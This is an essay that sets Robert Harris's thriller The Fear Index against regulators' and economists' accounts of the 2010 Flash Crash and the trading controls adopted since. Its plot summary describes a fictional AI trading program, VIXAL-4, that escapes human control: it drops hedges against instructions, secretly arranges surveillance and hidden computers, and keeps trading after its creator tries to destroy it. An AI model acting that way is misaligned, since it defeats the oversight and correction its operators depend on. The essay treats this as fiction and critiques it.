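# Robert Harris's The Fear Index and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

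## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the official findings

*The Fear Index*, a 2011 thriller by the British novelist Robert Harris, is about a hedge fund whose self-learning trading program, VIXAL-4, escapes its creator's control. Harris set the story on 6 May 2010, when US share prices actually collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, so readers can compare the plot with what regulators and economists later found.

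The Flash Crash was a fall and rebound in US share and futures prices on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, touched 9,872.57 shortly after 2:45 p.m. Eastern time, about 995 points or 9% below the previous day's close. It ended the day down 347.68 points, or 3.2%. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares and other securities, published these figures twelve days later in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They called the decline and rebound "unprecedented in its speed and scope". CNNMoney (2010) put the market value that briefly disappeared at $1 trillion.

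### Markets and trading programs in 2010

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order names a price and waits in the book. A market order trades at once, taking the best price on the other side, then the next best, until it is filled. If the book holds bids for 100 shares at $20.00, 100 at $19.90 and 100 at $19.50, a market order to sell 250 shares uses up the first two bids and drives the price down to $19.50. If there were bids for 10,000 shares at $20.00, the same order would leave the price unchanged. Traders use the word liquidity for a market's capacity to absorb orders without the price moving much.

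Market makers supply much of the market's liquidity. They quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and they profit from the difference. They don't want to keep what they buy, so those who have bought too much in a falling market have a strong reason to stop buying.

By 2010 computers did most of this work. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when, how much or at what price to buy and sell. Some programs are simple, such as one that splits a pension fund's large order into small pieces over an afternoon. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a very fast form of algorithmic trading that buys and sells in large volume but holds only small positions for short times. US share trading grew from about 3 billion shares a day in 2003 to nearly 10 billion in 2009. In 2001 a small market order in a share listed on the New York Stock Exchange took about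 25 seconds to execute. Within ten years it took about 2.5 seconds. According to the CFTC and SEC, fast proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, had become the dominant suppliers of liquidity in US shares. Most of them had no duty to stay in the market when prices moved against them.

The crash began in futures, not in shares. A futures contract on a share index is a bet on where the index will stand at a later date, settled in cash. The E-mini, traded electronically in Chicago, follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and each contract is worth $50 times the index. An investor who owns a broad range of shares and fears a fall can sell E-mini contracts, so that if share prices drop, the gain on the futures makes up for the loss on the shares. Holding offsetting positions like this to limit losses is called hedging. Short sellers also try to profit from a fall.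 They borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less before returning them. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and rich clients, use short selling freely, often to make a profit and not only to hedge.

Futures and shares move together because arbitrageurs profit when their prices diverge. If the E-mini becomes cheap relative to the shares in the index, an arbitrageur buys the E-mini and simultaneously sells either the shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a single share. Heavy selling of futures in Chicago therefore leads to selling in New York within moments.

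### The afternoon by the clock

The regulators' full report came out on 30 September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted its summary. On 6 May, investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month, was 22.5% above its opening level. Traders call it the fear index, hence Harris's title. Buyers were also pulling back from the E-mini, where standing bids had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

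At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. It used a program, which the regulators call the Sell Algorithm, rather than asking a dealer to handle the block or having someone enter the orders by hand. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

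Only two single-day sales of that size or larger had taken place in the E-mini in the preceding twelve months, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the whole order in about twenty minutes.

**2:41 to 2:44 p.m.** At first the market absorbed the selling. HFT firms were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume. The Sell Algorithm set its pace by volume, so it sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought it sold equivalent amounts of shares, and SPY also fell about 3%.

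Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same positions among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. Standing bids fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-mini dropped another 1.7% to 1,056, its low for the day.

**2:45:28 p.m.** The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic. Stop-loss orders turn into orders to sell when the price falls to a set level, and one such order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic suspends trading when the exchange's computer detects that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders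 during the pause, but nothing executes, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that begins each day. The safeguard had already stopped the E-mini several times in the financial crisis of autumn 2008. On 6 May, the pause was long enough for some buyers to return. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then climbed.

The Sell Algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of the order after that, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb a sale of this size when buyers were present.

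Between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., as the futures recovered, the trouble moved to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to halt after a sudden price move, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Several firms told the regulators that they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices. Others traded by hand, which limited them to a few shares, and a significant number left the market altogether.

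After market makers withdrew, some shares had no real bids left, only stub quotes. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and those who didn't want to trade could satisfy the rule with placeholder prices that nobody was meant to accept. Market orders were executed against these quotes, so some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

That evening the exchanges cancelled the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. The CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were ETFs, and 7,416 of the trades were at five cents or less. Short sales made up about 70% of the sales that hit stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Nobody would choose to borrow a share and sell it for a penny, so these were presumably automatic orders with no lower limit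 on the price.

Large companies mostly escaped the absurd prices. Procter & Gamble fell furthest of the 30 Dow shares, dropping 36% from its 2:40 price to $39.37, and 3M fell 18% to $67.98. Twenty-six of the 30 fell less than about 10%, and the exchanges cancelled no trades in any of the 30. Across the whole market, more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Because of the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades, an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price got nothing back. By about 3:00 most prices were normal again.

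### The blame and the objections to it

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can set off extreme price moves when the market is already under stress, especially if the program ignores price. They also concluded that high volume is a poor guide to liquidity. In May their staff had reported no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, while adding that they could not completely exclude them. (Five years later US prosecutors accused a London futures trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash.)

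Waddell & Reed had said in May that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, described the sale as genuine hedging in response to bad news and maintained that its markets had worked properly all day. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded on 6 May, and less than 9% of volume while the order was running. Several market participants in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the fund's sale had caused the crash.

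CME's percentages are correct, but they are shares of total volume, which counts a contract again each time one fast trader sells it to another. It is more useful to compare the Sell Algorithm's sales with all the selling by traders who meant to keep their positions. By the regulators' count, those traders sold a net 80,000 contracts or more from 2:32 to 2:45, while buyers who meant to keep their positions took only about 50,000. The Sell Algorithm's 35,000 contracts were a little over two fifths of that selling, far more than CME's 1.3%. Other traders, who had their own reasons to be frightened that afternoon, did more than half of it.

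### Why selling by volume can feed on itself

A program that sells 9% of the last minute's volume sells slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one, on the assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. That assumption can fail when the program's own sales create the volume.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Other investors trade a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 9% of that, or 1,800, in the first minute. If each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, those sales add 1,800 to the volume, the program sells 1,962 in the next minute, and its pace soon settles just below 2,000 a minute. If fast traders instead buy the contracts first and trade them among themselves, so that each changes hands six times before someone keeps it, the same 1,800 contracts add 10,800 to the volume. The program then sells 9% of 30,800, or 2,772, in the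 next minute.

| Minute | Contracts sold if each trades once | If each trades 6 times | If each trades 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 10,560 |

If each contract changes hands *k* times, every contract the program sells leads it to sell another 0.09 × *k* contracts in the next minute. If *k* is below about 11, that number is less than one and the selling levels off, but above that the selling grows every minute until the order runs out. The number of people who want to own the contracts is the same in every column. A falling price ordinarily slows a seller down, but this program's instructions did not take price into account.

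The 27,000 contracts that HFT firms traded in 14 seconds would, at 9%, justify about 2,400 more sales in the following minute, although those firms had bought only about 200 contracts net. Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, described the same mechanism in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, saying that the hot-potato trading sped up the 75,000-contract sale and "probably" increased its effect on the price.

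### What the fast traders did

Kyle also studied the E-mini account by account, with Kirilenko and two other economists. Their paper, *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 trading accounts. The records did not label anyone a market maker or a high-frequency trader, so the economists sorted the accounts by behaviour. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held very little, with an end-of-day position averaging no more than 5% of the day's volume and only small swings from minute to minute. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They used only data from 3 to 5 May to sort the accounts, so that trading during the crash could not affect the labels.

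On those three calm days, about 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all volume. Yet as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or before it, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. These holdings were far smaller than an order for 75,000 contracts, or even the gap of some 30,000 between lasting sellers and lasting buyers, so the fast traders could pass the contracts along but could not hold that many themselves.

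The economists then tested whether the fast traders had behaved differently during the fall. For each second they related the change in a group's holdings to recent price changes:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i)/0.25 + ε(t), for i = 0 to 20

Here *y* is the number of contracts the group holds and *p* is the price. Dividing by 0.25 converts the price change into ticks, the smallest steps in which the E-mini can move. The coefficient δ measures how strongly the group returns to a low holding, and the β terms measure how it reacts to prices over the last 20 seconds. The equation also has one set of extra coefficients for the minutes of the fall and another for the recovery. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the extra coefficients for the fall differed significantly from zero, and a test of the whole pattern gave little sign of a change, while the Market Makers' pattern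 did change.

That result is limited because the fall supplied only about 800 seconds of data, and failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. The economists also note that the 16 accounts may represent only some kinds of high-frequency trading. These accounts traded futures, not the individual shares where the strangest prices appeared. The study does not independently confirm the official findings, because the regulators based part of them on an early version of the study.

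Still, it explains how HFT can worsen a fall without starting one. High Frequency Traders tend to trade just before the price moves. On the calm days they made about 34% of the sales that hit standing bids, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped a step. Right after the drop their share was 15%. In ordinary trading this habit costs slower traders a fraction of a tick. On 6 May, when hardly any bids were left, it meant competing with the mutual fund company for them. The fast traders' early buying softened the fall, but their later selling made it steeper. The 2,000 contracts they sold before the pause were an ordinary amount for them, yet the price fell hard as they sold. Kyle concluded that their inventories were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it.

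### Other readings

Economists and data analysts have disputed several parts of this story. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen focus on the arbitrageurs. In the regulators' account, these traders carried the selling from futures into shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue instead that the link between markets broke down, so the large seller had to rely on whatever buyers happened to be in one market. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares in which prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since a panic could also drive arbitrageurs away. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara dispute the starting time more than the mechanism. Their measure of "toxic" order flow, meaning trade in which market makers are likely to lose to better-informed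 traders, was already abnormal hours before the crash, which makes the sale at 2:32 look more like the final trigger than the origin. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the Sell Algorithm never sent orders that would execute at once, only offers that waited for a buyer, and such offers do not use up the available bids. That would undo much of the regulators' case, but Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen examined the fund's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do execute at once.

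## What The Fear Index takes from the crash and what it invents

Robert Harris had the idea for *The Fear Index* long before the Flash Crash. He told Jeff Glor of CBS News, in the interview *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris*, that it began more than twelve years earlier. He wanted to write a "1984" for the new century, in which a private corporation with new technology threatened human freedom, as the state does in Orwell's book. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, he decided that finance was probably the best setting. He had just begun writing when the Flash Crash happened, and he said it "could have come straight out of my novel".

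Harris took the book's date and climax from the crash, but he already had his subject. He still wrote about a thinking machine, although he had time to find out what had happened. The novel appeared on 29 September 2011, almost exactly a year after the regulators blamed the crash on a crude selling program in a frightened market.

Harris was interested in power. In a radio interview, KNPR's *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein*, he said that anyone who wants to write about it should look at computers and financial markets, which he thought shaped people's lives more than political parties do. He said the machines were supposed to work for people, yet it felt as if "human beings have started to work for the machine". He described the market's linked computers as "not alive in any recognizable sense" but slightly outside human control. This description is closer to the regulators'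 account of the crash than to his own plot, in which one program comes alive.

The plot draws more on *Frankenstein*. Harris opens the first chapter with a line from Mary Shelley's novel. In *Robert Harris*, a feature for the Independent, Tonkin (2011) points out that Shelley invented her story beside Lake Geneva, where Harris sets his hedge fund.

Harris returned to the subject in May 2021, when a House of Lords committee asked three novelists what kept them awake at night. In the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he calls the Flash Crash "a warning of just how alarmingly things could develop", though he grants that it did no long-term damage. By then he feared AI less than a cyberattack that would knock out phones and cash machines, the kind of collapse behind his later novel *The Second Sleep*. He also worried less about any particular technology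 than about what people do with it. Sky broadcast a four-part television version of *The Fear Index* in February 2022, with Josh Hartnett in the lead. On Penguin's podcast (2024), Harris mentioned "novels about AI" in passing among the many kinds of book he had tried.

### How VIXAL-4 is supposed to work

Alexander Hoffmann, an American physicist, built the program. He used to work at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which dismissed him after an earlier learning program of his began to spread through its computers. He now runs a $10 billion hedge fund with Hugo Quarry, an Englishman who handles the clients. The fund has made 83% in three years while markets fell, and on the morning of 6 May the partners are showing investors the fourth version of its trading program.

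Hoffmann begins his pitch with the VIX. He defines it through variance swaps that run for thirty days: the index is the square root of their par rate. Paul Langley quotes this definition in *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, a short essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology. A variance swap is a bet on how much an index will fluctuate. One side pays a fixed rate, and the other pays according to the index's actual variance. The par rate is the fixed rate that makes the bet fair to both sides. Taking the square root turns variance into volatility, which traders quote as a percentage per year.

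The VIX is an annual figure, and dividing it by the square root of 12 converts it to a monthly one. A VIX of 24 implies a typical move of 24 ÷ √12, or about 7%, over the coming month. If the VIX rises by 22.5%, as it had by 2:30 p.m. on the real 6 May, it reaches about 29 and the implied monthly move grows to 8.5%. The index measures what investors will pay for options, and they pay more when they are afraid of a fall.

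VIXAL-4 builds on the VIX by scanning news and other writing on the internet, counting words connected with fear, such as "panic", "dread" and "anthrax", and relating the counts to price movements. Hoffmann's theory is that digital media spread fear faster than ever and that frightened people behave predictably, so a program that detects the fear early can sell before they do.

None of the investors notices the gap in this pitch. Hoffmann tells them that fear words correlate with recent market fluctuations. But journalists write "panic" because prices have fallen, so the correlation would exist even if the words predicted nothing. To make money, the program has to find cases where the words appear before prices move. Hoffmann leaves that to machine learning. VIXAL-4 revises its own methods as it collects more data, and nobody at the fund needs to approve the changes.

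### The program's day

In an extract from *The Fear Index* published by City A.M., Hoffmann puts the morning's trades on a screen. He expects the program's usual pattern of hedged positions but finds enormous bets on falling prices. The first is so large that he thinks the decimal point is in the wrong place.

| Company | VIXAL-4's position | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 6 million shares sold short at $62 | $372 million |
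| Wynn Resorts | 1.2 million sold short at $124 | $149 million |
| Exelon | 3 million sold short at $41.50 | $125 million |
| Vista Airways (fictional) | 12.5 million options to sell at €7.28 | €91 million |
| Accenture | 1.5 million options to sell at $52 | $78 million |

The values for the options assume that each covers one share. A standard US contract covers 100, which would make the Accenture bet implausibly large. An option to sell gains value when the share falls below the agreed price. If Vista Airways dropped to €5, each option would be worth at least €2.28, and the whole position about €28 million. If the share rose, the fund would lose only what it had paid for the options. Short sales are riskier because the loss keeps growing as the price rises.

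One of the investors, Klein, knows the companies' results by heart, can't make sense of any of it, and asks whether an asteroid is about to hit the earth. Vista's passenger numbers are up 12% and it has raised its profit forecast. Wynn's new resort in Macau is taking in money very fast.

Then Bloomberg and CNBC show the wreckage of a Vista Airways plane at a Moscow airport. Almost a hundred pages later, Harris reveals that terrorists brought it down and that VIXAL-4 had picked up a warning posted on a jihadist website while the plane was still in the air.

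As the day goes on, the program drops all its hedges. Ganapathi Rajamani, the fund's chief risk officer, objects, and Quarry, focused on the profits, fires him. Rajamani threatens to report the company and dies in a lift shaft. Meanwhile, someone seems to be using Hoffmann's name to persecute him. An antiquarian bookseller has sent him a first edition of Darwin's book on the emotions and insists that Hoffmann ordered it. He finds surveillance cameras in his home and office, apparently installed on his instructions, and discovers that he owns a warehouse he has never seen, full of computers.

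Hoffmann works out that VIXAL-4 is behind all of it and sets fire to the warehouse as prices collapse in New York. He ends up in hospital, but the program goes on trading from somewhere else, and the fund has made a huge profit from the crash. Quarry accepts his new position with a slight bow. The company's slogan now ends with a prediction that the company of the future will be alive.

### Set against the real afternoon

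Harris researched the share prices. Procter & Gamble really was trading at about $61.50 just before its plunge, and Accenture was one of the shares that briefly traded at a penny. He presumably chose both companies because their shares fell so sharply.

Apart from automation, VIXAL-4 has little in common with high-frequency traders, although the novel's readers have often taken it for one and Langley calls it something of an extension of high-frequency trading. Its advantage comes from information, while high-frequency traders depend on being a fraction of a second early. It also takes much longer and larger positions. On 6 May, the fast traders together held at most about 4,000 E-mini contracts, worth some $220 million at that day's prices. VIXAL-4's short position in Procter & Gamble alone is larger than that, and the program has held it since the morning.

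The real high-frequency traders did not go out of control either. Kirilenko and colleagues found little sign of this in the E-mini, although Tonkin wrote in 2011 that high-frequency trading "had in effect run riot, cutting loose from all human control".

The Sell Algorithm is the closest real counterpart to VIXAL-4 in size. The three short positions in shares on Hoffmann's screen, which shows only part of the fund's trading, come to about $645 million. That is less than a sixth of the $4.1 billion of futures that the mutual fund company set out to sell. But the Sell Algorithm followed only trading volume, without using news or predicting the market. The real sale was also a hedge, whereas VIXAL-4 becomes dangerous when it stops hedging.

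Harris also makes a single hidden agent responsible for the crash. The regulators described many programs and traders, each following rules that made sense to whoever wrote them, and a result that nobody had planned.

Human control also contributed to the crash, and this is where the novel differs most from the record. In the book, disaster follows because people stop supervising the machine. In the real crash, firms' automatic trading halts gave people time to check the data but also took buyers out of the market. The halts were a sensible precaution for each firm, but they made things worse for the market as a whole.

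Even the profit would have been harder to make than it looks. If VIXAL-4 had bought back all six million Procter & Gamble shares at the day's low of $39.37, it would have made about $136 million, but very few shares traded at such extreme prices. Buying at 10% below the 2:40 price would have made about $40 million, and an order for six million shares would have pushed the price up. The penny trades in Accenture would have been no use, since the exchanges cancelled them. Prices also recovered so fast that the program would have had to close its bets within minutes.

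### Programs that read the news

Harris thought he was making up the part of VIXAL-4 that turned out to be the most realistic. He told KNPR that after finishing the novel he discovered it was already quite common for trading programs to take account of topics trending on Facebook and Twitter. The practice was also secretive. Tonkin quotes a 2011 paper for a British government study in which a team led by Gautam Mitra of Brunel University complained that even the companies selling machine-readable news would not reveal who traded on it.

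Two false reports have since given some idea of what happens when a market reacts to a headline in seconds. One came on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow fell 143.5 points, about 1%, and recovered fully in less than five minutes. *The Politics of Algorithmic Finance* (2015), a review essay on Harris's novel, compares the episode with the Vista Airways bet, on the grounds that in both cases the programs did what their designers intended. The essay says only that algorithms "allegedly" picked up the tweet, but it also credits them with much of the speed of the recovery, following work by the media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford. The timing fits automatic trading well, but people can read a tweet too, and a price chart doesn't show whether people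 or programs sold.

The second case went the other way. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling steeply because of Donald Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10:10 a.m. Eastern time, posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had said no such thing in the television interview from which the story seems to have grown. CNBC put the claim on air, and Reuters repeated it from CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was suddenly up 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news, the gain vanished within minutes, and the index ended the day 0.2% lower. (Two days later Trump announced a pause of much the same kind.)

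It is even less clear how much of that buying was automatic. The claim went uncorrected for several minutes on a channel that plays on trading floors all day, long enough for people to act on it, and they had lost so much in the previous days that they badly wanted it to be true. Programs that read headlines probably joined in, but human buying alone could explain the price move.

Both episodes expose a weakness in VIXAL-4's business model. The Vista warning was true, and the program detected it before anyone else did. A program that sold on the false Associated Press tweet sold at the bottom, and one that bought on the false tariff headline bought at the top, unless it was fast enough to reverse the trade. Detecting fear quickly is only profitable if the fear is justified or lasts for a while, and a program that can't check a report can't tell in the first seconds whether either is true.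 The 2025 jump also shows that hope can move prices as violently as fear, but Hoffmann's list contains no hopeful words.

M. A. Orthofer, reviewing *The Fear Index* in The Complete Review (2012), accepted the premise of a program that reads the news but rejected nearly everything Harris built on it. He thought no program could sift the world's information as well as VIXAL-4 does, and that ordering a book in someone else's name to frighten him was far beyond any computer of the time. He concluded that the novel was too implausible to work as a warning and would, if anything, reassure people. His point about ability has held up poorly, since AI agents in 2026 routinely read documents and place orders online. He also complained that ordinary automated trading offered plenty of nightmares, which Harris passed over to write about a machine with a mind, and that complaint still holds.

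### Three readings of the novel

Langley agrees that modern finance is monstrous, but he objects to imagining it as a monster that has escaped its maker, as in *Frankenstein*. He thinks this is disempowering because it leaves people with nothing to do except despair, as Hoffmann does. He would rather have social scientists show how markets work in physical and technical detail, because the detail reveals how fragile and changeable markets are.

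The Flash Crash is a good example for Langley. In the novel, VIXAL-4 carries on after Hoffmann burns down a building full of computers, whereas in the real crash a five-second pause in Chicago was enough for buyers to start coming back. The faults were in settings and rules that people can rewrite, such as a selling program with no price limit or a quoting duty that a penny bid could satisfy. But Langley doesn't show that the novel has made any reader feel helpless. Harris told the Lords committee that his role was more to scare people and stimulate their imaginations than to say how to fix anything. The committee had invited him because its members worried that politicians lack imagination, so there, at least, the fright led to questions about policy.

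Nitzan and Bichler (2014), in *The Capitalist Algorithm*, deny that VIXAL-4 escapes, quoting the novel's line that it was "simply behaving like a hedge fund". They are political economists who regard capitalism as a system of power, in which every investor must try to beat the average. VIXAL-4 has that goal built in, and on their reading it pursues the goal to the end, triggering a crash to lower the average and betting on the crash to raise its own returns.

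The arithmetic behind this is sound. A fund's lead over the market is its own return minus the market's. If the market falls 9% and a fully hedged fund makes nothing, the fund is 9 points ahead. A fund that has bet everything on the fall makes 9% and is 18 points ahead. This explains the dropped hedges without assuming malice or even consciousness. However, the same bet leaves the fund 18 points behind if the market rises 9%, so wanting to beat the average is not by itself a reason for a program to stop hedging. The program would also need good reason to expect a fall, or the power to cause one.

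Their theory explains the real crash less well. The mutual fund company was trying to limit its losses, and the market makers who withdrew were avoiding risk. If fear of loss is the same competition as seen by those who are losing it, then the theory fits any trade, so the crash is no evidence for it.

*The Politics of Algorithmic Finance* defends fiction as a source. It concedes that the novel's accuracy is questionable and that the trading programs of 2015 were not sophisticated enough to threaten the world economy. But it argues that what happens inside automated markets is extremely hard to observe, and that a novelist can make fears visible before they become actual events. One of its best examples is the trading floor. In Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* (1987), young men in shirtsleeves sweat and roar. At Hoffmann's fund, four dozen analysts with doctorates in maths or physics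 sit whispering at their screens, looking after the program that does the trading. The scene makes Harris's remark about people working for the machine easy to grasp.

The essay underrates data. It suggests that what happened on 6 May was still unclear five years on, which was partly true, but Kirilenko and colleagues could work out from the trading records how much the fast traders held. Outsiders couldn't, because the records were confidential, and fiction can't fill that gap. The novel's advantage is in showing what might happen inside the firm. Transaction records would not show that a chief executive had fired the one person asking where the hedges had gone. Emails and testimony might, if an investigator knew to ask for them, and a scene like Rajamani's dismissal gives a fair idea of what to ask.

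## Circuit breakers and trading controls since 2010

The US share market already had circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far, on 6 May 2010. Regulators and exchanges introduced them in October 1988, a year after the Dow lost almost 23% in a single day. They covered shares, options and index futures together, but they did not trigger during the Flash Crash.

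In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro (2010) told a Senate subcommittee that the Dow had bottomed out 9.16% below the previous day's close. The first circuit-breaker threshold was 10%, but a slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading, because after 2:30 p.m. the exchanges stopped trading only if the Dow fell 20%, to about 8,700.

This late-day exemption was a response to the only earlier time the breakers had tripped, on 27 October 1997. The Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m. that day, and trading stopped for half an hour. Soon after it resumed, the fall reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day at 3:30. The total loss was just over 7%, and regulators and exchanges agreed that this did not justify an early close. In 1998 they raised the thresholds and made late halts much less likely, and the Flash Crash began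 two minutes after the weaker late-day rule took effect for the day.

The breakers also followed only the Dow, so a collapse in one company's shares could not trip them. Some exchanges had their own ways to slow trading. When a share fell by roughly 1 to 3% within 30 seconds, the New York Stock Exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower manual auction. Other exchanges kept trading in the meantime and could do so at lower prices. Schapiro reported a dispute about whether the slowdown attracted buyers or sent sell orders to markets with fewer buyers.

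### The repairs of 2010

The first new rule, which the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June, paused trading in an individual S&P 500 share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC extended the rule to the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and some ETFs in September, and to the remaining listed shares in June 2011.

These pauses had two weaknesses. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy share. SEC official David Shillman described the other in Financial Advisor's *Flash Crash One Year Later and Preventive Cure Still Elusive* (2011), saying he did not want individual shares to stop at low thresholds while the index went on trading. His worry was reasonable, since arbitrageurs had carried the selling from futures into shares on 6 May.

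The next rules dealt with the stub quotes that had produced the penny trades. The SEC (2010) approved them in November, and from 6 December 2010 market makers in the larger shares had to quote within 8% of the best price on any exchange. If the best bid was $40, a new bid had to be at least $36.80. The allowance was 20% near the open and close, and 30% for shares outside the pause scheme. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to replace it. These rules remove the absurd prices, but they don't keep buyers in the market. A market maker can comply with a bid for 100 shares, and the permitted range moves down whenever the best bid does.

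The SEC had adopted a short-selling rule before the crash, but it was not yet in force. Under the rule, once a share has fallen 10% from the previous close, short sellers may sell only above the best bid for the rest of that day and the next. This prevents them from using up the remaining bids, as they did on 6 May.

The Market Access Rule controls firms' orders rather than prices. Only brokers and other members can send orders to an exchange, but some brokers had let clients use their identification codes to trade directly, without any checks. Schapiro compared this to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license". The rule, which the SEC (2010) adopted on 3 November, requires automatic checks that block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive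 control", with narrow exceptions for sharing them with another broker.

None of this would have stopped the Sell Algorithm, because the fund could afford the sale and intended to make it, and the SEC's rule doesn't cover futures. In 2010 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange already rejected any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, but a program that sells in small orders never reaches that limit. In 2020 the CFTC adopted broad principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, and left the details to the exchanges.

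The last reform was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Regulators had needed almost five months to reconstruct the afternoon of the crash, partly because each market kept its records differently. Schapiro hoped the database would give the SEC most of the data in real time. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers began reporting only in 2020, and they have until the next morning to file. Since then brokers have fought over the cost and over privacy. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, and that July a federal appeals court overturned the arrangement for sharing the cost. The database also leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini orders with which the crash began.

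### Limit up-limit down

In 2013 a better mechanism began to replace the single-share pauses. Under limit up-limit down, exchanges may not execute a trade outside a moving price band, so the bad trade doesn't happen in the first place. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the body of exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA that runs the system, gives the formula:

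Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the preceding five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The band is 5% for large companies and heavily traded ETFs priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

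Shares in a large company with a reference price of $40 can trade only within 5 percent of that price, between $38 and $42. On 6 May 2010 Accenture fell from about $41 to one cent. With this band in place, the exchanges would have refused every trade below $38. Once the lowest offer to sell had dropped to $38, a 15-second "limit state" would have begun. If nobody had bought the shares on offer in that time, and the sellers had not withdrawn, trading would have paused for five minutes and reopened with an auction.

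The share price can still fall, but more slowly. Suppose that each pause ends with the price another 5% lower, at $38, then $36.10, then $34.30. Halving the price would take 14 pauses, lasting well over an hour, and reaching a cent would take about 160, lasting more than two full trading days. An auction can set a lower price than this if buyers offer no more, but it gives them time to place orders.

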